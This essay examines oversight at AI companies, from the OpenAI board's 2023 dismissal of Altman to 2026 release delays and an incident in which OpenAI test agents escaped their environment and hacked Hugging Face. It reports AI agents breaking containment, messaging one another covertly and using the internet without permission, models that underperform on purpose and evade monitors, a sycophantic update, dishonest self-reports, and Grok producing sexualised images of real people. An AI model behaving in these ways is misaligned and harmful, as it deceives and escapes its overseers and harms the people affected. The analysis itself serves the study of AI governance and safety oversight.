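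Directors said they learned of other important matters late or by chance. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and testified that she was used to the board "not being very informed about things." Shivon Zilis, a former director and close associate of Musk, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

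### The case against Altman

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six. Sutskever and the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, could then outvote Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. On the nine-member board, they would have needed a fifth vote.

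At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her claims with Kwon, Brockman or several other people they concerned, and told OpenAI's lawyer that doing so had not occurred to him. The memo listed people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

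Some of Sutskever's complaints came from his own experience. He said, for example, that Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. But where he repeated what Murati had told him, the directors still had only one witness. They would have found it hard to investigate further in secret, because Altman was normally their main source of information about the company and would probably have heard if they had interviewed a dozen of his staff.

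### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that after a "deliberative review process" the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The announcement gave no examples and did not cite safety as a reason. Brockman also lost his board seat. He was supposed to stay at the company but quit the same day.

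The directors had not consulted Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI over five years. In its first public response, Microsoft said it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the news surprised him and that he could not get clear reasons from the directors. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

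OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That weekend the directors also considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which side had proposed it. Toner testified that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026). The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

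Meanwhile, Altman and Nadella were talking to D'Angelo about terms for Altman's return. On Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They issued a statement standing by Altman's dismissal, and Murati told Nadella she was not putting her name on it. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. She also told him the directors did not care if everyone quit.

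Nadella offered to hire Altman, Brockman and the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, days after voting to dismiss Altman.

Without Sutskever, supporters of the dismissal still had three of the board's four remaining votes. But Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On the night of 21 November, the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO,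 OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff on 29 November that the new board had promised an independent review and given Microsoft a non-voting observer.

Microsoft's leaders also discussed possible new directors with Altman in a text thread. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the new directors, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella testified that he had only made suggestions. Of the 14 people Microsoft put forward, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann joined the board, and not until March 2024. This looks more like influence than control, though OpenAI relied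 so heavily on Microsoft that its objections must have been hard to ignore.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors kept their formal authority until they chose to give it up. But they lacked real authority, because they needed other people's cooperation to run OpenAI and had secured very little of it before they dismissed the chief executive.

The directors first needed a successor to Altman, and they chose Murati, whose complaints had helped persuade them to dismiss him. According to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done much to legitimize it herself by telling her staff what she had told the board. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart"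 and that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted. She also said her concerns about Altman were entirely about management. She may have wanted him to manage better but not to leave, and the directors should have found out whether she wanted him gone before they announced her appointment.

The directors also failed to win over the staff, who had to weigh one phrase about candour against the word of a leader they knew. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." The directors may have withheld specific examples because these could have exposed Murati as their source, and because Altman could have challenged any that rested on second-hand evidence. But it was hard to persuade hundreds of employees to risk their company without telling them why.

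Many employees also had money at stake, while the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. Staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. For example, an engineer who held $1 million in shares and saw a 60 percent chance that they would become worthless if Altman stayed away would have expected to lose $600,000 by accepting the dismissal. The same engineer would have risked little by signing the letter once most colleagues had signed, especially after Microsoft promised to match employees' pay.

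Many employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues did, so this does not prove that they signed for the money. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible, because they could go together and continue the same work. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability," according to The American Bazaar. He testified that he had been trying to reassure customers. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting a new company.

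The offer also weakened the safety argument for refusing to reinstate Altman. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, he would have led them at a for-profit company that the nonprofit did not control. Even a director who distrusted him could reasonably have preferred to have him back at OpenAI, with a new board and an investigation. Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Altman told staff on his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

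The board's dependence on Altman for information contributed to all these problems. Because the directors did not trust his reports, they worked in secret, so they could not test their evidence, prepare the staff or sound out Microsoft. An independent investigator with access to company records might have given them evidence they could show others. In March 2024 the new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which at least lets employees report problems without going through the chief executive.

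### Safety, management or accountability

The new board commissioned a review of the dismissal from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security," or out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. Some people see the dismissal as a safety check that failed, a view that the disputes over the DSB support but the review does not.

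The finding is compatible with the directors' complaints about safety reviews. A director who cannot trust what the chief executive says about a model's approval has lost one way to oversee safety, even if that model does not worry her. But there is no sign that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a model.

WilmerHale's client was a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, and OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but was too removed from the investigation to judge it.

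The evidence best supports a second explanation, that the directors made a personnel decision and carried it out badly. WilmerHale found that they had the right to dismiss Altman, though his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Two of the directors largely confirmed this. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner acknowledged that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, and that the directors had not looked at their personnel files.

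A fairer process would also have been risky. Altman gathered enough support in a weekend to reverse the decision, so a week's notice might have let him prevent the vote. But if the directors had questioned Kwon and the others first, they would have had either a stronger case or a reason to drop it.

Altman's supporters can argue that his return was legitimate because the board was unaccountable. Four directors, elected by neither shareholders nor staff, removed the head of a major company and would not properly explain why. If Toner did tell the executives that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission, employees had good reason to doubt that the board would protect their work. Employees also saw more of Altman than the part-time directors did, and nearly all of them wanted him back.

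However, OpenAI had made its directors independent of investors so that the board could put the mission ahead of profit. The board lost to a partner that had invested billions of dollars and to employees who held shares, while members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm had no say. The staff letter shows that the dismissal was unpopular, but a board with a duty to the public will sometimes have to make unpopular decisions.

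Musk's 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's shadow looms over OpenAI*, alleged that Altman and Microsoft had forced out the directors and installed "compliant allies." But D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, which is hard to reconcile with that allegation. Altman did not return to the board until March 2024, after the review.

The episode shows that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. But one case is not enough to estimate how often boards would lose such a conflict. OpenAI's board faced a popular chief executive, an imminent share sale and a partner that could employ the whole staff, and another board might face none of these.

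The episode is also a poor guide to what would happen if directors blocked a release. Employees who would leave with their chief executive might not leave over a three-month delay, and the directors could cite a test result instead of a general loss of trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could now halt a release without removing anyone.

### What the trial settled

The trial produced private texts and detailed sworn accounts of events that OpenAI had previously described only in general terms. But several witnesses had personal interests. Murati now runs another AI company, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers. The witnesses' admissions are therefore more persuasive than their accusations. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked his evidence, and Toner conceded that the board had not heard from Altman, though neither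 had much to gain by saying so.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). A ruling on the merits would have addressed whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether Altman had misled the directors or deserved to lose his job. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

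## Model releases that were approved, delayed or withheld

Decisions about individual models show more directly than Altman's dismissal whether someone with a safety concern can hold up a release, because the directors who dismissed him were not trying to stop a particular model. For each decision, it helps to ask who raised the concern, who could have stopped the release, who decided, how long it took, what the developer gave up and what followed.

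### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One employee told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The company said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff.

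Under OpenAI's rules at the time, safety staff could advise against a release, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decision. Once the company had fixed a date for GPT-4o, the model would launch unless testers found something alarming within the week. A firm deadline can therefore mean that a release goes ahead unless someone stops it, even when the rules require approval first.

OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium", low enough for release under its framework. More testing might have led to the same decision, but a week of testing leaves little time to follow up an odd result. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but not harm to vulnerable users. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and cited the model's rushed testing. OpenAI denied causing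 his death.

### The GPT-4o update that felt wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Its account does not identify who made the decision.

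The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It could act this quickly because it still had the earlier version and the problem was in its own app.

The testers had a worry they could not quantify, as Roger Boisjoly did before the Challenger launch. OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good.

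### Grok's edited photographs

In late December 2025, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking the chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or undressed. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

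Musk ran xAI, which makes Grok, and no independent body there could overrule him. CNN reported on 8 January 2026 that he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had objected at a recent meeting to restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around that time. xAI replied to CNN's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Musk and X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced.

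X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update after about three days without a government asking, whereas xAI took roughly two weeks to impose a comparable limit, under heavy pressure.

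CNN relied on anonymous sources and did not show that Musk had rejected a specific safeguard that would have prevented the images. Still, the product's loose limits matched the preferences he had expressed, and he had the power to change them. His general views on AI risk would have been a poor guide to those limits, because a chief executive can sincerely fear that AI will destroy humanity and still consider most content restrictions a nuisance. In court that spring, Musk portrayed himself as a leading advocate for AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

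### Delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified at the same trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's report from the courtroom. He said the committee had many other times asked for more data before its final review, and that waiting for the data had delayed the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

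Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that a body outside a chief executive's control has delayed releases at a frontier developer, although as the committee's chair he had an interest in showing that it worked. The committee also seems to do more in practice than its written powers suggest. If it carries out a final review, management has to wait for the review to finish, so members may not need to discover a problem and organise a halt before a release.

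The committee can also slow a release more easily by asking for data than by demanding a delay, because it only has to ask a question that management can't yet answer. It doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous or accuse anyone of carelessness.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two delays of a day each would be much less significant than two of three months. The concerns may not have been about catastrophe, since Kolter had told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee also considers ordinary safety problems, such as chatbots that damage people's mental health. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority or that the committee asks only for delays management would accept anyway.

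Its resources give some reason for doubt, because all its members are part-time and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

### Slowing down Astra

After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

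On 6 August 2026, after several days of its own evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and continued the rest. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

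OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, on 1 September, it formally rated Astra as Critical, which triggers the framework's halt on development, and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had sensibly acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof, but it was also deciding what would count as adequate safeguards while it waited to restart. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards that it should have defined beforehand under its own framework.

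OpenAI has not said how much the delay cost, but it referred to "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, so a workload that costs $10 million to run would need about $2 million more. A spokesperson said that the release itself had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

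OpenAI has not disclosed whether the chief executive or a delegate approved Astra's release. The SSC presumably also cleared the model, given the final review that Kolter described, but the announcements of 1 and 3 September do not mention the committee.

The weeks of extra work seem to have improved Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of prohibited hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

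But Astra is harder to supervise than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to. It could also sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can be confident that a model that recognises tests so well will behave well. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

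This makes it harder to call the release a success for caution. Everyone who approved Astra would have relied largely on the same tests, so adding more approvers would not have helped if the model behaved differently when it recognised those tests. The delay did lead to a stricter procedure for internal deployment. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff use them, then restricts their use for a period before widening access.

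### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It was the second such pause in three months, and the company expected to need more, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Three days later, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told him that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with a task without permission, sometimes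 using outside tools that might be unsafe.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and calls the decision a delay. Zeff, however, wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models.

This is the clearest public case of staff concerns stopping a commercial release. It also appears to result from OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic update, to treat problems including deception as reasons to block a launch. The researchers in 2026 had test results and a previous model for comparison, while the testers in 2025 had only an impression. It is easier to show that a model has become worse than that it is dangerous.

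OpenAI also gave up relatively little by holding back GPT-6.1. It had released Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers missed an upgrade but still had access to a leading model. The company also had people to impress, because it announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference. The failures Jain described are too specific to dismiss as public relations, but a company with no product on the market and no officials watching might have judged them differently.

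### Anthropic's restrictions and delay

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Financial Times reported that trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had encouraged the restriction. In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, describing the company as "deliberately more conservative" about that launch.

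A restricted release is a compromise between releasing a model publicly and withholding it. Organisations that run important software can use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything similar, and the developer still earns some money. But the developer chooses who gets this advantage, and each additional user makes a leak more likely.

The trustees' encouragement is weak evidence of their power. They have no veto over an ordinary release, and Anthropic's executives may have wanted the restriction anyway. Their power would be better tested if they wanted a restriction that the executives opposed.

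By August, Anthropic was publicly less cautious than OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

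Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. This is unusual, since most of the other delays followed a bad test result or an accident. The decision also affects the start of training, before there is a model to test.

The six-week delay may have little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This small figure is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can apply what it learns once training starts.

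Postponing dangerous capabilities is only one purpose of a delay. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the model's weights even if the model arrived only days later than it otherwise would have. The delay should therefore be judged mainly by what Anthropic's staff finish before January, although outsiders will find this hard to check. A critic who looked only at the release date could conclude that Anthropic had gained a reputation for restraint while giving up very little.

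### Requests from the government

Governments can also slow a release. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. A staggered release reaches some users before others, so the request was to delay access for some users rather than cancel the release.

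A request is weaker than a legal veto, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government that buys its products and could regulate them. In August, the administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay.

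Officials' views can change as quickly as a chief executive's. In September, three months after the request to OpenAI, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He believed that the people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop the country's progress because it was ahead of China.

A government can also refuse to use a model. The Pentagon reaffirmed a ban on Mythos on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Losing such a customer may hurt a developer, but it does not stop others from using the model.

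Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but argued that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. An outside regulator, unlike nearly every internal reviewer, would not depend on the company for pay or promotion, but it would usually know less about the model. A government that wanted to win a race with China might also approve a release that the company's own researchers opposed. An outside veto therefore works best as an addition to internal ones, because a dangerous model would then be released only if both the company and the regulator approved it.

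### Structure or the person in charge?

The public record does not fit well with the idea that a company's structure determines its decisions. If structure did determine them, one would expect similarly structured companies to behave alike, and each company to behave consistently until its structure changed.

| Decision | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Delay, or time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
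| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff | OpenAI's leadership | No delay |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI; no person named | Withdrawal began after three days |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Users and governments | xAI, run by Musk | About two weeks |
| Two formal delays at OpenAI, dates unknown | SSC | SSC | Undisclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic; trustees reportedly encouraged caution | Anthropic | About two months until a safer version |
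| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI; no person named | Some weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI; no person named | October launch cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident; announced by Amodei | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August but delayed training in November, under the same chief executive and much the same division of authority. OpenAI's chief executive kept the formal right to approve releases from the rushed tests of 2024 to the withheld model of 2026. The main structural change during that time came in October 2025, when the SSC gained legal force. This may have helped, but no public evidence shows that the committee initiated either of the 2026 decisions about Astra.

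Altman led OpenAI throughout, so a fixed personality does not explain the record either. He was cautious at least once before 2026. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that in the summer of 2025 he indefinitely delayed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, because released weights "can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model that August, after a few more weeks of tests. Altman seems to have been more willing to wait when a mistake would be permanent, as the expected-loss calculation for voting rules would recommend.

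His beliefs about the danger probably changed as well. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and he was publicly calling for a slowdown. His company also had better tests, more political attention and a leading model already on sale. All of these changed within a few months, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Isolating the effect of structure would require a case in which someone blocked a release that the person in charge wanted. Kolter's two formal delays are the only candidates, and management may have agreed with them. In every other case where a company delayed or withheld a release, its leaders announced or at least defended the decision. The outcomes therefore match the views of the person in charge more closely than the formal division of authority. The Grok case also fits this pattern, but it isn't a close comparison because it concerned abusive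 images rather than catastrophic risk.

Structure still affects what those leaders know. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 could change the decision only because their results reached someone willing to act on them. A procedure that reliably brings bad results to a receptive chief executive is valuable, but it offers much less protection if that chief executive or a successor is unwilling to act on them.

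### Vetoes that nobody hears about

The public record is also a biased sample. Journalists and lawyers look for warnings when a company overrules its reviewers and a model causes harm, but cases where the reviewers prevail usually go unreported. In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned of the two formal delays only because Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter answered a lawyer's question under oath.

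Suppose a developer's reviewers object to ten proposed releases. The company holds back six of the models and releases the other four, so the reviewers prevail 60 percent of the time. One of the four then causes a scandal, and the objection to it becomes public. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders know of only one objection, which management overruled, and conclude that the reviewers are powerless. If the company publicises the six releases it held back, outsiders see the reviewers prevail in six cases out of seven, or 86 percent.

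Companies have reasons to publicise some delays and hide others. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can reassure regulators and advertise its capabilities. Disclosing that a release was delayed because staff had skipped a test would only embarrass the company. A developer preparing to sell shares might hide a delay that would worry investors, or announce one to look responsible.

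A safety committee can be effective without vetoing anything. If a product manager knows that the committee would reject a feature, the manager may never propose it. A committee that deters every bad proposal would then have no vetoes on record, and neither would a committee that everyone ignored, so counting vetoes cannot distinguish the two.

Needless delays are even harder to identify. GPT-6.1 might have been harmless, but outsiders will probably never be able to check. A list of withheld models therefore cannot show how often a company's reviewers are too cautious.

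OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require an annual public report on progress towards its mission, which the company could use to make its record easier to judge. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the first report when and how its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) delayed models. To be useful, the disclosure would also have to include the objections that the committee or management rejected, with the date and reason for each.

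## Stopping systems that are already running

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold up a model's release, but a model can also do harm while staff are testing it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left their permitted environment during tests at OpenAI and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a veto over releases would not have applied. Stopping the model was up to the people who ran and monitored the tests.

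### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The tests measured how well models could hack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI gave the dates of the main human decisions in a technical report published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision to stop |
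| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a hacking test | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–6 July | An internal server crashed, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Responders had closed the weakness they knew about | Hacking tests resumed |
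| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The best chance to stop the test was probably on 27 June, when the on-call staff had traced the alert to the right test and found that agents were using the server to pass messages. OpenAI does not explain why they thought the test could continue. They may have reasoned that a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. It is also unclear whom they advised and whether they could have stopped the test themselves.

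Eight days later, the people leading the response to the crash lacked information their colleagues already had. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the messages between agents and their significance "were not apparent" to those leaders. They treated the crash as a break-in through a known weakness, fixed the weakness and let the tests restart. Agents had internet access again within about a day.

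The decision whether to restart the tests was easier to get right than the one on 27 June, because the tests had already stopped. Someone only had to withhold permission until staff understood what the agents had been doing since May. OpenAI's account does not name anyone who approved the restart.

A week after the break-in ended, and 23 days after the advice to continue, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Staff acted within hours of recognising the danger, but stopping the model everywhere took longer. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, and two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July staff found one more version still running, which shows that an order to stop a model works only if someone knows every place it is running.

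OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It estimates that the monitors it now uses, which read agents' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. No such monitors were running on these tests, according to Not For Private Gain. The estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. A warning can also reach the right people without leading to a stop, as the June alert did.

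### What executives and directors were told

After working out the scope of the incident, OpenAI's teams reported regularly to executives. The company has given no date for the first report, and it is not publicly known whether any executive heard about the June alert or agreed to the July restart. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The next day, a spokesperson said that the SSC was overseeing the review, so the committee must have known by then.

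It matters more whether the SSC knew anything earlier. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether OpenAI had told the committee about the previous failures to contain agents. The committee had no chance to use its powers if OpenAI had not told it. If OpenAI had, the committee might have questioned the restart, and its members would share responsibility for letting the tests continue.

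Outside investigators have not settled this either. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. That period excludes the May observations, the 27 June advice and the response to the crash. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about why people let them keep running.

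The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, also studied the incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training can produce agents that pursue their own goals and hide what they are doing. It warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

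Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The objection is a little unfair, since the panel did mention the neglected security practices, but the paper's emphasis on oversight fits the timeline better than the panel's emphasis does. Better-behaved agents might never have broken out, but by 7 July OpenAI's staff had seen these agents misbehave several times, and the company still restarted the tests.

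### Permission to end an experiment

After the incident, OpenAI gave the staff who respond to its most serious alerts, who rank well below the chief executive, the option to end the experiment concerned. The alerts now go out at any hour, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. OpenAI's August rule allows another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous test could run for about an hour, compared with the 23 days that passed after the June alert.

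OpenAI is also building systems that would end a test automatically if nobody answered. Other new tools would let responders halt every test of a certain kind at once instead of finding each copy.

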